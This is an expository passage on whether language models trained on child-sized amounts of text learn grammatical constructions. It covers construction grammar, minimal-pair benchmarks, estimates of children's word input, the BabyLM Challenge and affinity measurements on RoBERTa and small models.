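# Can language models learn grammatical constructions from as much text as a child hears?

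## What is a construction, and when has a language model learned one?

In linguistics, a construction is a learned pairing of a grammatical form with a meaning or use. For example, English speakers know where "let alone" can go in a sentence, and they know that "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid" implies he is even less likely to like squid. Construction grammar is a family of theories that describe a whole language as a collection of such pairings, which children learn from the language they hear. Linguists can test part of that claim with language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict words from large amounts of text. These models learn to handle many constructions without any built-in rules of grammar. Most of them learn from far more words than any child hears, however, so researchers have begun to train models on amounts closer to what a child hears. Whether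 those models succeed depends a good deal on what counts as having learned a construction.

### Forms that carry meanings

The approach took shape around "let alone". In *Regularity and Idiomaticity in Grammatical Constructions*, Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor (1988) distinguished what speakers must know from what they can work out. A speaker who knows "red", "ball" and how adjectives modify nouns can work out "red ball". Grammars of the time explained as much as possible this way and treated the rest as an appendix of idioms. Fillmore and colleagues defined an idiom as something a person could fail to know while knowing everything else in the language. They argued that the appendix is very large and that much of it is regular. For example, English speakers can form endless phrases like "second cousin three times removed", but the ordinary rules for nouns and numbers neither produce nor explain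 them.

Some idioms, such as "by and large", are fixed word for word. Others are patterns with gaps to fill. In "The more carefully you do your work, the easier it will get", each "the" is a fixed slot, which takes one particular word, and the comparative phrase after it is an open slot, which takes any word or phrase of the right kind. This "the" does not behave like the ordinary article, and English does not otherwise make a sentence by putting two such phrases side by side. The pattern also has its own meaning, that the degree of the second half depends on the degree of the first.

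"Let alone" has the same double character, and nobody could deduce all of its properties from the words "let" and "alone". In "I doubt he made colonel in World War II, let alone general", the speaker doubts two things, and the listener has to put both ranks on one scale, where doubting the lower rank strengthens doubt about the higher one. "Let alone" joins words much as "and" does, but "Shrimp and squid Moishe won't eat" is grammatical, while "Shrimp let alone squid Moishe won't eat" is not. The phrase mostly occurs in negative settings, though Fillmore and colleagues give the exception of parents who let a boy "drink whiskey, let alone Coke".

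The linguist Adele Goldberg extended the idea from such oddities to the simplest sentence patterns in books published in 1995 and 2006. In the article *Constructions* (2003), Goldberg counts any pattern as a construction if some part of its form or function does not follow from its components or from other constructions. Many in the field also count fully predictable patterns if speakers meet them often enough to store them. Even "red ball" looks less simple on this view, since "red" names different colors in "red hair" and "red grapefruit", as Goldberg (2026) points out in *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*.

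The best evidence for the wider claim comes from verbs and their objects. "Liza bought a book for Zach" can mean that Liza bought the book on Zach's behalf, as a present for someone else, because he was too busy to go to the shop. "Liza bought Zach a book" can only mean that Liza intended Zach to have it. The verb and nouns are the same in both sentences, so Goldberg attributes the difference to the pattern of a verb followed by two objects, which carries a sense of transfer. Even with an invented verb, as in "She mooped him something", the pattern suggests some kind of giving. The sense of transfer also explains why "Liza sent a book to storage" sounds fine but "Liza sent storage a book" sounds wrong, since a storeroom cannot receive a gift.

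The constructions below recur in the experiments on language models.

| Construction | Example | Fixed words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess | It was so big that it fell over | so, that | Too much of a quality causes a result |
| "Let alone" | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma | let alone | The second item lies further along a scale than the first |
| Article, adjective, number, noun | a beautiful five days | a / an | The adjective describes the whole stretch as one unit |
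| Noun, preposition, noun | day after day | none, but the two nouns must match | Repetition or succession |
| Comparative correlative | The more, the merrier | the, the | The second quantity changes with the first |
| Conative | He kicked at the ball | at | An attempt, with no promise that it succeeded |
| "Way" construction | He pushed his way into the room | way | Movement along a path that the mover makes, often with difficulty |
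| Double-object form | She gave him a book | none | Transfer to someone who can receive it |
| Prepositional form | She gave a book to him | to | Movement of a thing to a goal, which with other verbs may be a place |

Construction grammarians hold that children learn all of these from examples, using general mental abilities. Goldberg and Suttle (2010) describe an approach that assumes no inborn principles specific to language. Most linguists in the generative tradition, which Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, disagree. They treat grammar as a system of rules that can be studied apart from meaning. They argue that the core of this system is too complex for children to infer from what they hear by general learning alone, so children must be born with part of it, a "universal grammar". They place patterns like "day after day" outside the core, in a periphery that both sides agree children learn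 from examples.

Goldberg argues from that concession that if children can learn the irregular patterns from examples, they should be able to learn the regular ones in the same way, because regular patterns are more frequent and, if anything, easier. A generative linguist would object that more frequent patterns aren't necessarily easier to learn, since the case for universal grammar rests on how abstract the core rules are as well as on how often children hear them. The argument also leaves open how many examples a general learner needs. Language models can help answer that question, because experimenters can control exactly what text they are trained on.

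### From text to probabilities

A language model consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to make predictions from text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets those numbers. Software cuts the training text into tokens, the units the model works with. A common word is usually one token and a rarer word several, some of which resemble prefixes and endings. The training program then picks a position in the text, has the model assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and adjusts the parameters so that the actual token would get a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this across the whole text, often more than once. Nobody marks the nouns or explains what a sentence means. Anything the model learns about constructions comes from which words occur together and in what order, which linguists call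 distributional learning.

Models differ in which text they can use to make the prediction. A left-to-right model, such as those in the GPT family, predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides. This matters for constructions because the evidence for one often comes late in the sentence. In "It was so big that it fell over", a left-to-right model has to predict "so" from "It was", while a masked model can also use "that it fell over".

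To score a whole sentence with a left-to-right model, researchers add up the logarithms of its predictions:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2, given word 1) + log P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) + …

For masked models, which do not give this sum directly, *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) uses the usual substitute, which is to hide each token in turn and add up the log probabilities of the original tokens. With either method, longer sentences tend to score lower, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. *CxMP* therefore divides a left-to-right model's score by length.

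### Pairs of sentences as a test

A grammatical sentence can be very improbable. Chomsky's example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was very improbable when it first appeared, yet English speakers accept its grammar and reject the same words in reverse. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests whether it has learned what "grammatical" means. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and random guessing would pass half the time.

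Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why comparing the probabilities of two sentences can test a model's grammar. They treat a sentence as the product of a message and a process that puts the message into words, sometimes with errors. A sentence's probability depends on how likely people are to express its message and on whether the wording is grammatical. If both sentences in a pair convey the same message, the first factor cancels and the remaining difference in probability reflects grammar. If they do not, the difference in message can outweigh the difference in grammar. For example, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because English texts mostly refer to one moon.

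Critics have objected that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that if a model knows grammar, one probability threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. Hu and colleagues reply that no such threshold should exist even for a perfect speaker, since a grammatical sentence about something odd can be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence about something ordinary. Their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese support this, and also show that differences in probability within pairs correlate with differences in human ratings. The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it means the test depends on the quality of the pairs.

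The standard collection of pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) produced 67 sets of 1,000 pairs across 12 areas of English grammar, including agreement, question formation and the placement of words like "ever". A script generated the pairs by filling linguists' templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. When native speakers judged a sample of the pairs, the majority picked the intended sentence 96.4% of the time, and individuals did so 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%. A model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, so scoring a little above chance is not impressive. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, report 86.1% for a model that learned from only 100 million words and 81.2% for a related model that learned from 10 million.

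*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP's sentences for their low structural variety and implausible content. Implausibility does limited harm, because both members of a pair are equally strange ("Sam ran around some glaciers"). Coverage is the larger problem for constructions. Most of BLiMP concerns general grammar, and Weissweiler, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* that many constructions have no close ungrammatical counterpart to pair them with.

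### Three things "learned" can mean

In the least demanding sense, a model has learned a construction if it predicts the form. For example, it gives "a beautiful five days" a higher probability than "a five beautiful days", or it restores "alone" when a researcher hides that word after "let". (The probability that a masked model gives to the hidden original word is called global affinity.) But learning simpler patterns can produce the same results. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found that in one 100-million-word training text adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. A model could prefer "a beautiful five days" for that reason, without having learned the construction.

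A model can also extend the pattern to new words. "Day after day" is common enough for a model to store whole, so predicting it correctly is little evidence that the model has learned how the open slots work. Rozner and colleagues generated 400 phrases of this type from 100 nouns and four prepositions, rated how acceptable each was, and looked separately at the acceptable phrases that never occur in the training text of their strongest small model. If that model still predicts that the noun after "upon" will match the noun before it, it has learned a constraint on the slot, though not necessarily that the phrase expresses repetition.

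In the third sense, a model has learned a construction when it draws the right inference from it. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", a person concludes that helping Emma is harder. Oba and Sugawara test this by following such a sentence with two statements, one that Emma is harder to help and one that Lisa is, and checking which the model finds more probable. Unlike the sentence pairs in BLiMP, both statements are grammatical, and they differ only in how well they fit the earlier sentence. When Oba and Sugawara checked the test with native speakers, the majority chose the intended statement 96.65% of the time.

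A model can appear to have this kind of understanding when it is only using world knowledge. "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" fits well after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", but it would fit after almost any sentence about rocks. In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) therefore run each item again with "or" in place of "let alone", and credit the model only if "let alone" shifts its preference more than "or" does. They also balance the wording so that a model that always prefers "easier" to "harder" gains no advantage.

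The gap between the senses is easiest to see where one form serves several meanings. Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right*, compare three sentences:

- "It was so big that it fell over": the size caused the fall.
- "I was so happy that I was freed": the release caused the happiness.
- "I was so certain that I saw you": neither caused the other.

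Only the first sentence needs its "so", since "It was big that it fell over" is ungrammatical. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (2025) uses such facts and finds strong traces of even subtle constructional properties in a model's predictions. A masked model that gives "so" a high probability in the first sentence and lower probabilities in the others has distinguished the patterns. This is more knowledge than earlier tests had found in models, but it concerns where "so" must appear. It does not establish that the model would treat the size as the cause.

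Construction grammar needs the third sense as well as the first two, because it defines a construction as a form paired with its meaning. The first two might be enough for a theory that defines grammar as form alone. Scivetti and colleagues conclude that, for research on children, a model can stand in for a learner of constructions only if it acquires both form and meaning. Tests of the third sense are also the most likely to underrate a small model, because many require it to follow instructions or apply labels such as "entailment", skills that a child-sized training text hardly teaches. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two plain sentences avoids that requirement, so the same test can be used on a model trained on 10 million words and one trained on a trillion.

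## How much language does a child hear, and how much do models read?

By age 12, a child has heard between about 14 million and 144 million words, depending on the family and on how researchers count. RoBERTa, a masked language model used in many experiments on constructions, learned from about 30 billion words. Newer models learn from trillions, far more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Much of the argument over what language models can tell us about children is about this difference.

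### Counting a child's words

Researchers estimate how many words a child hears by recording a sample and multiplying, because nobody has recorded everything a child hears from birth to adolescence. In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley visited 42 families in Kansas for an hour a month until the children were three. Their 1995 book reported that children of professional parents heard more than three times as many words an hour as children of parents on welfare. They extrapolated this to a difference of 30 million words, which became famous as the "30-million-word gap". The estimate is based on about 30 hours of recording per family and mostly covers words that adults addressed to the child. In 2019 Douglas Sperry, Linda Sperry and Peggy Miller also counted talk around the child, in five American communities. They found wide differences between families of the same social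 class and a much less clear gap between classes.

Small recorders have since replaced the visitor. A child wears one for up to 16 hours a day, and software named LENA counts the adult words spoken nearby. It excludes television, as *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* explains, but includes conversations between adults that aren't directed at the child. In one comparison, its counts correlated with those of human annotators at 0.73, which is good enough to rank households roughly but leaves a fair amount of error in any single total.

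Most papers on language models take their figure for children from recordings of this kind that Jill Gilkerson and colleagues published in 2017. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) used these recordings to estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or roughly 5,500 to 19,000 a day. That is 24 to 84 million words over 12 years, and they rounded the upper figure up to 100 million. The common statement that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13 is based on the same recordings.

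That total is a rough estimate. LENA's norms come from children aged 2 to 48 months, according to *Home-literacy environments and language development in toddlers with Down syndrome*, so about two-thirds of the 12 years is extrapolated from these younger children. The total also leaves out reading. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated that someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which is more than the highest rate in the recordings. Frank also gave a wider range for speech, from 100,000 words a month in homes with little talk to about a million. The table shows the totals by ages 5 and 12 at each yearly rate.

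| Estimate | Words a year | By age 5 | By age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, lower limit | 1.2 million | 6 million | 14 million |
| Warstadt and colleagues, low end | 2 million | 10 million | 24 million |
| Warstadt and colleagues, high end | 7 million | 35 million | 84 million |
| Frank, upper limit | 12 million | 60 million | 144 million |

A hundred million words is therefore a generous allowance for most children, but a child at Frank's upper limit would pass it at age eight. The children at the bottom of the table matter more for theories of learning, because they learn their language too. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by age five, and estimates that they have heard about 50 million words by then. On the table's figures, they could have heard as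 few as 6 million.

*The education word gap emerges by 18 months* found that the number of words Australian children hear differs with their parents' education. Differences between cultures are larger. Warstadt and colleagues note that speech addressed to children can vary tenfold or more across cultures and social groups. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, adults address very little speech to young children. Researchers also disagree about which words count. Studies of children learning English suggest that they learn a lot from speech addressed to them and little from what they overhear. If that held everywhere, most of the words in LENA's count would contribute little, and the true figure would be far below 100 million. But Tsimane children do learn Tsimane, so either overheard speech teaches more than the English studies suggest or a small amount of direct speech is enough.

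### Counting a model's words

The text a model reads is easier to count, when its developers publish the details. RoBERTa, which Facebook's researchers released in 2019, learned from 160 gigabytes of text, which Rozner and colleagues put at about 30 billion words. That figure is plausible because it works out to about 5.3 bytes a word. A byte holds one letter or space, so this is roughly the length of an English word with the space after it.

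RoBERTa's training set contains 30 billion words, which is 300 times 100 million and 3,000 times 10 million. A child who hears 100 million words in 13 years hears about 7.7 million a year, and would need about 3,900 years to hear 30 billion. BERT, RoBERTa's 2018 predecessor, learned from more than 3 billion words, which the same child would take about 390 years to hear.

Llama 3, an open model that Meta released in 2024, learned from as many as 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The number of words is smaller, because rarer words take several tokens and about 17% of the training text was computer code. If the total is roughly 10 trillion words, it is 100,000 times what a child hears by early adolescence, and hearing it at the same rate would take 1.3 million years. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics,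 gives 92,000 years for ChatGPT. The two estimates differ mainly because they are for different models.

### Why the difference matters

Generative linguists argue for an inborn universal grammar by pointing to patterns for which children seem to hear too little evidence. English questions are one example. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?", and a child could explain this with either of two rules: move the first helping verb to the front, or move the helping verb of the main clause. The rules give different results only for more complicated sentences. From "The man who has gone has seen the cat", the first rule produces "Has the man who gone has seen the cat?", which no English speaker says. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, if children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules and still always choose the right one, something inborn must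 guide them.

Language models, which have no built-in grammar, look like a counterexample. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi concluded that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, replied that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data, and that learning from so little is the central mystery. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman had worked out the general form of this objection in 2022. It has four steps:

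1. A model's success shows that a child could succeed only if the model had no decisive advantage over the child.
2. Large models learn from hundreds to a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears.
3. The extra text is a decisive advantage, because it contains plenty of the evidence that children rarely meet.
4. So the success of a large model does not show that a child could learn the same thing from language alone.

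Warstadt's *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition* treats the first step as a matter of degree. The larger a model's advantages, the less its success implies about people. Hardly anyone disputes the second step, so the argument depends on the third, which is more convincing for some constructions than for others.

The difference in quantity seems to matter more for rare constructions than for common ones. Rozner and colleagues counted "let alone" 439 times in the 100 million words that trained their strongest small model, which would be one example every 11 days if spread over 13 years. At the same rate, 30 billion words would contain about 130,000 examples. With that many, a model could store many of the phrase's typical contexts and do well on tests without working out a general pattern, while a child has to infer the pattern from far fewer. Children hear so many examples of common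 patterns such as "She gave him a book" that a three-hundredfold increase seems much less likely to supply something they lack.

Wilcox and colleagues give two reasons why memorising is a real concern. Large models sometimes reproduce long passages of their training text word for word, which people do only with effort. Text from the web may well also include linguistics textbooks and articles, so a model's training text could contain linguists' explanations of the same sentences that researchers use to test it. Outsiders often cannot rule this out, because developers keep their training text secret.

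Wilcox and colleagues also point out that newer, larger models predict how long people take to read each word less accurately than some smaller models. The larger models may be too good at guessing rare words, and so predict that people will read those words faster than they do. This ability could come from having more parameters as well as from training on more text, so the finding supports the third step only indirectly.

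Wilcox and colleagues argue that evidence against the poverty of the stimulus has to come from a model trained on no more examples of the pattern being tested than a child typically hears. This is stricter than a limit on total words, because 100 million words of text could still contain far more examples of "let alone" than a child hears, particularly if most of it came from books.

### Replies to the argument

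The argument assumes that the model stands in for the child. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* instead treats RoBERTa as a stand-in for the language from which children draw their sample. The question is then whether the statistics of English contain enough information to tell constructions apart, and more text helps because it gives a better estimate of those statistics. RoBERTa's predictions did separate most of the constructions in the study. This matters because a learner can use word statistics to tell constructions apart only if the statistics contain that information.

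However, information that a model can detect in 30 billion words may be too sparse in 100 million, much as a poll of 30,000 voters can detect a narrow lead that a poll of 100 would miss. RoBERTa's text also came from books, news, web pages and Wikipedia, and very little of it resembles what adults say to a three-year-old. The study shows that the information exists in English, but not whether the English a child hears contains enough of it.

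Another reply is that a model's extra text makes up for resources that children have and a text-only model lacks. Frank lists inborn expectations about objects and people, the sights and sounds that accompany speech, and conversation in which adults often simplify what they say. The RoBERTa study adds that children act on the world and take part in conversations, so they may sample language more strategically than a model that passively receives text. But nobody knows how many words it takes to make up for seeing a dog while someone says "dog", so this reply doesn't establish that 30 billion words is a fair allowance.

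A small model that fails might have succeeded with a child's other advantages, so its failure is weak evidence about children. Success without those advantages is stronger evidence, and Warstadt concludes that positive results are generally more relevant to people than negative ones. Small models also have some advantages over a child. For example, their text is already divided into words, while a child has to find the words in a continuous stream of sound. Wilcox and colleagues consider this advantage too small to matter much for grammar and meaning.

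Finally, a large model can show what is learnable in principle. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, accept that an earlier study showed this for questions such as "What did the student make?", in which the listener has to understand "what" as the thing made. In that study, a model with billions of parameters, trained on web text, had learned one shared way of handling this link across several kinds of sentences. So a learner without built-in grammar can acquire the link if it gets enough text. This is evidence against the view that no general learner could do so, but the poverty of the stimulus is a claim about what children can learn from the evidence they get. Desai and Nair also want models to match children's timing. Children show signs of knowing the link at about 18 months, when they have heard between 3 and 11 million words (at 2 to 7 million a year). A model that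 learned it from 100 million words would have read no more than a 12-year-old has heard, but far more than a toddler has.

None of these replies rescues the direct inference from a large model to a child. The obvious remedy is to train models on less.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Researchers had trained small models before, but on different texts and with different tests, so the results were hard to compare. In December 2022 a group that included Warstadt, Leshem Choshen, Aaron Mueller and Ethan Wilcox announced the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on a fixed amount of English. The "Strict" track allowed 100 million words. The "Strict-Small" track allowed 10 million, which the organisers equated with a child's first two to five years of input. A "Loose" track kept the 100-million-word limit on language but allowed other material, such as images, music and code.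 Models trained within these limits are human-scale models, which learn from at most about as many words as a child encounters by early adolescence.

The first round of the BabyLM Challenge drew 31 papers and 162 models. The winner of the Strict track scored 85% on BLiMP, compared with 84% for Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. So a model trained on a human-scale amount of text can match one trained on far more, at least on the general grammar that BLiMP covers.

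The organisers supplied a training text, the BabyLM corpus, whose contents have changed considerably since the first round. The table shows the changes to the 100-million-word version, in millions of words.

| Source of the text | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with young children (the CHILDES archive) | 4.2 | 28.4 |
| Adult conversation | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 21.8 |
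| Educational video subtitles | 10.2 | none |
| Children's books and stories | 8.8 | 25.5 |
| Other books | 9.5 | none |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | none |
| Total | 98.0 | 98.8 |

In the 2023 version, about 56% of the words came from transcribed or scripted speech, and about 40% came from sources meant or suitable for children. The organisers wanted mostly speech because some forms, such as passives, are much more common in writing, while "I" and "you" are more common in talk. They could not use only speech to children because fewer than 10 million transcribed words of it were available. The larger CHILDES figure for 2026 may overcount what children hear, since a significant part of that archive is the children's own speech, as Bazin and colleagues point out.

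The 10-million-word version is a random sample of the larger one, with the same share of film dialogue and encyclopedia articles, so it matches a young child's input only in amount. The exact mixture may not matter much for a model. In the studies they reviewed, Bazin and colleagues found no consistent link between test scores and the proportion of speech in the training text.

From the second round, in 2024, participants could choose their own text within the word limit. The winner, GPT-BERT, is the strong small model in Rozner and colleagues' experiments on constructions. Its makers combined equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages, and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories generated by a much larger language model, which had itself learned from far more than 100 million words. According to Bazin and colleagues, only about 19% of the combined text was transcribed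 speech and about 10% was speech to children. Rozner and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the amount of a child's input but not the kind.

The competition is now in its fourth round, with a workshop scheduled for October 2026 in Budapest. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. The Strict and Strict-Small tracks remain, but the organisers have removed toxic text from their corpus, because earlier versions contained more of it than BERT's training text did. A new track combines English, Dutch and Chinese, using text from *BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection that aims to provide the equivalent of 100 million English words in each of 45 languages. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate Chinese competition, which had 18 teams in its final stage.

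The organisers have dropped the separate tracks for models that also learned from images or from a larger model's feedback, partly because few people entered. No image model had beaten the organisers' own baselines, and no feedback model had beaten the best entries in the Strict track. So far, small models have not done better on these tests when given something like the surroundings and conversation that are said to help children. Researchers may not yet have found a good way to use pictures and feedback, so the result does not show that children gain nothing from their surroundings or from conversation.

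### Reading the same text many times

A model limited to 100 million words of text usually trains on that text several times. Each complete run through the text is called a pass, or epoch. The organisers trained their own 2023 baselines for 20 passes. Over 100 million words, that comes to 2 billion words, counting repeats, or about 260 years of listening at 7.7 million words a year. The winning team that year made hundreds of passes. Three hundred would bring the total to 30 billion, the number of words in RoBERTa's training text.

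The organisers first defended unlimited passes over the training text by arguing that people remember what they hear and can go on learning from the memory. Brains do replay recent experience, which is some evidence for this. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify equating replay with repeated training, even though the comparison assumes a lot about how children learn. A child hears most sentences once and probably does not retain them word for word.

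Since 2025 the rules have allowed models in the Strict track to process at most a billion words in total, counting repeats, and those in Strict-Small at most 100 million, which usually means 10 passes through the training text. Choshen and colleagues set these limits because they consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, and because more computing power had gone with better scores in the 2024 round, which favoured well-funded teams. They decided against limiting computation itself, partly because by some estimates these models are unlikely to use more of it than a child's brain does.

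Training on the same text repeatedly makes a model less comparable to a child, though not as much as training on the same number of new words would. After twenty passes over a text with 439 examples of "let alone", a model still has only those 439 sentences to generalise from, whereas 2 billion words of new text would contain almost 9,000. The extra passes give the model more chances to extract a pattern from the same sentences, or to memorise them. When Wilcox and colleagues varied the number of passes, they found that most of the benefit came within the first 20. That suggests that the very long training runs of the early rounds were largely unnecessary, but 20 passes are still more than a child's single hearing.

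Competition entries must now include checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Entrants save one after every million words up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and in the Strict track every 100 million up to a billion. Researchers can use them to see what a model had learned after its first pass, when it had trained on each sentence only once. Rozner and colleagues tested constructions on models from the 2024 round, which had no limit on passes, so their results show what a model can learn from 10 or 100 million words when it can train on them repeatedly.

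## Which constructions do models learn from 10 or 100 million words?

GPT-BERT, the strongest small model that Rozner and colleagues tested, learned the form of several constructions from 100 million words. When they hid either word of "let alone" in sentences that use the phrase, the model gave the missing word an average probability of about 94%. It also did well on phrases like "day upon day", even with nouns that never occur in that pattern in its training text. But other models trained on the same number of words gave "let" and "alone" less than 10%. So 100 million words can be enough to learn such a construction, but a model trained on that much text may well fail to learn it.

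*Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, by the same three researchers and Kyle Mahowald, introduced the method and applied it to RoBERTa, which was trained on 30 billion words. Those results are the benchmark for the small models.

### Measuring how words constrain each other

In "It is a secret so do not spill the beans", the other words almost determine the last one, so RoBERTa gives "beans" a high probability when a researcher hides it. In "He spilled the beans on the floor", many other words would fit. The probability of the actual word is its global affinity. A fixed slot should have a high global affinity, because a construction that requires one particular word leaves few alternatives. The number does not reveal which of the other words are responsible, however. To find that out, the researchers hide a second word and see how much the prediction changes. They call the size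 of the change local affinity. To measure the local affinity between "spill" and "beans", they take three steps:

1. Hide "beans" and record the probability the model gives to every word in that position (P).
2. Hide "spill" as well and record the probabilities for the same position again (Q).
3. Calculate how far apart P and Q are.

The last step uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two, M:

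JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no words. As an invented example, suppose only three words could fill the gap.

| Word in the gap | "Spill" visible (P) | "Spill" hidden (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| beans | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| truth | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| word | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 |

The divergence here is 0.53, so the model's prediction of "beans" depends heavily on "spill". If hiding "is" lowered "beans" from 0.90 to 0.88 and raised the other two to 0.06 each, the divergence would be less than 0.001. The measure is also directional, since "spill" may constrain "beans" more than "beans" constrains "spill". A full analysis covers every pair of words in both directions, so a 20-word sentence requires running the model 420 times instead of 20.

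Earlier studies mostly used prompting or probing. In prompting, researchers ask a model questions about sentences, and the model can fail because it does not understand the question. In probing, they train a small classifier on the model's internal numbers, and the classifier may pick up information that the model never uses in its predictions. Affinity needs no questions and, in most of these tests, no trained classifier. Its main practical limit is that it works only for words the model treats as a single token.

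### What RoBERTa's predictions separate

The hardest test used Zhou and colleagues' three look-alike patterns ("so big that it fell over", "so happy that I was freed" and "so certain that I saw you"). Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The classifiers told the first pattern, causal excess, from either of the others 68% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' answers to prompts suggested that they did not understand what caused what, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that language models cannot reliably tell the patterns apart.

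*Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* tested RoBERTa on 277 of these sentences using only the global affinity of "so", which is the probability the model gives that word. Because only causal excess needs "so", the researchers classified a sentence as causal excess if the probability was above 0.78. This rule was right for 272 of the 277 sentences (98.2%). They chose the threshold using the same sentences, but any value between 0.6 and 0.9 works almost as well. About two-thirds of the sentences are causal excess, so labeling all of them that way would have been right about 66% of the time.

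The 98.2% includes some corrections to the labels. The rule disagreed with the original labels on 11 sentences. The researchers reviewed those, relabelled three and excluded three more as too unclear. For example, "This was so funny that I had to buy another copy" was originally labelled as if the purchase caused the amusement. Because they rechecked only the disagreements, the corrected score is probably slightly too high. Without corrections, it is 266 out of 277, or 96%.

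In the five remaining errors, the sentence was causal excess and RoBERTa gave "so" too low a probability. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* lists them, including "a friend was so adamant that I tried it" and "I was so confident that I made changes on my own". Both sentences stay grammatical without "so", though their meaning changes, because "adamant" and "confident", unlike "big", can take a "that" clause by themselves. So a model could pass much of this test by learning which adjectives take "that" clauses. A learner of English needs to know this too, but it is narrower than knowing which event caused which.

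A further test is harder to explain that way. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom", "so" belongs with the second "that", because seeing you caused the excitement and the excitement caused the telling. The researchers collected or constructed 31 sentences with several "that" clauses and measured the local affinity between "so" and each "that". In all 31, the strongest link was with the "that" that introduces the result. Each sentence had at least two candidates, so random choice would get all 31 right less than once in two billion tries.

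Rules such as "choose the nearest 'that' clause" or "choose the last one" would not find the correct clause either. One sentence, about a debater who worked so hard on a friend's argument that he was too tired to debate, has five "that" clauses. The fourth is correct, and its link with "so" was more than 100 times as strong as that of any other clause. RoBERTa's predictions therefore reflect which clause states the result, regardless of the adjective before it.

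The evidence that RoBERTa separates the other two patterns, with "happy" and "certain", is much weaker. Neither requires a particular word, so global affinity cannot tell them apart. The researchers instead calculated the local affinities among seven positions in each sentence, such as "so", the adjective and the two verbs. All 49 values together did not separate the patterns. When the researchers kept only the five values that differed most between the patterns, the sentences fell into two rough groups. But they chose those five values using the same 40 sentences, and picking the most different of 49 measurements from so few sentences can produce some separation by chance.

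RoBERTa also did well on constructions with one or two fixed words. It gave high probabilities to "let", "alone", the "way" in "We made our way home" and both uses of "the" in sentences like "The more the merrier". The exception was the conative, as in "He kicked at the ball". When "at" was hidden, the model predicted "out", "at" and "over". The conative requires "at", but the rest of the sentence also allows other constructions.

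### The eight small models

Entrants in the 2024 BabyLM Challenge submitted 18 models trained on up to 100 million words and 32 trained on up to 10 million. Rozner and colleagues chose four from each group. Their method needs the words on both sides of a gap, so they could not use models that only predict from left to right. In each group they first chose GPT-BERT, which had won both competitions and can work either way, and then the best-scoring masked models. They left out one family whose way of splitting words into tokens did not suit their software, and included one weaker model so that the designs in the larger group would not all be closely related.

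Two of the chosen models were versions of LTG-BERT, the design on which GPT-BERT is based, and were trained only on the BabyLM corpus. Two were versions of BERTtime Stories, whose training text also included short stories generated by other language models. ELI5's training text included posts from the Reddit forum it is named after, where people ask for simple explanations. QE CL was trained on a version of the corpus filtered using an automatic quality score.

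Each model took the same tests as RoBERTa, on words that every model treats as a single token. The scores do not all measure the same thing.

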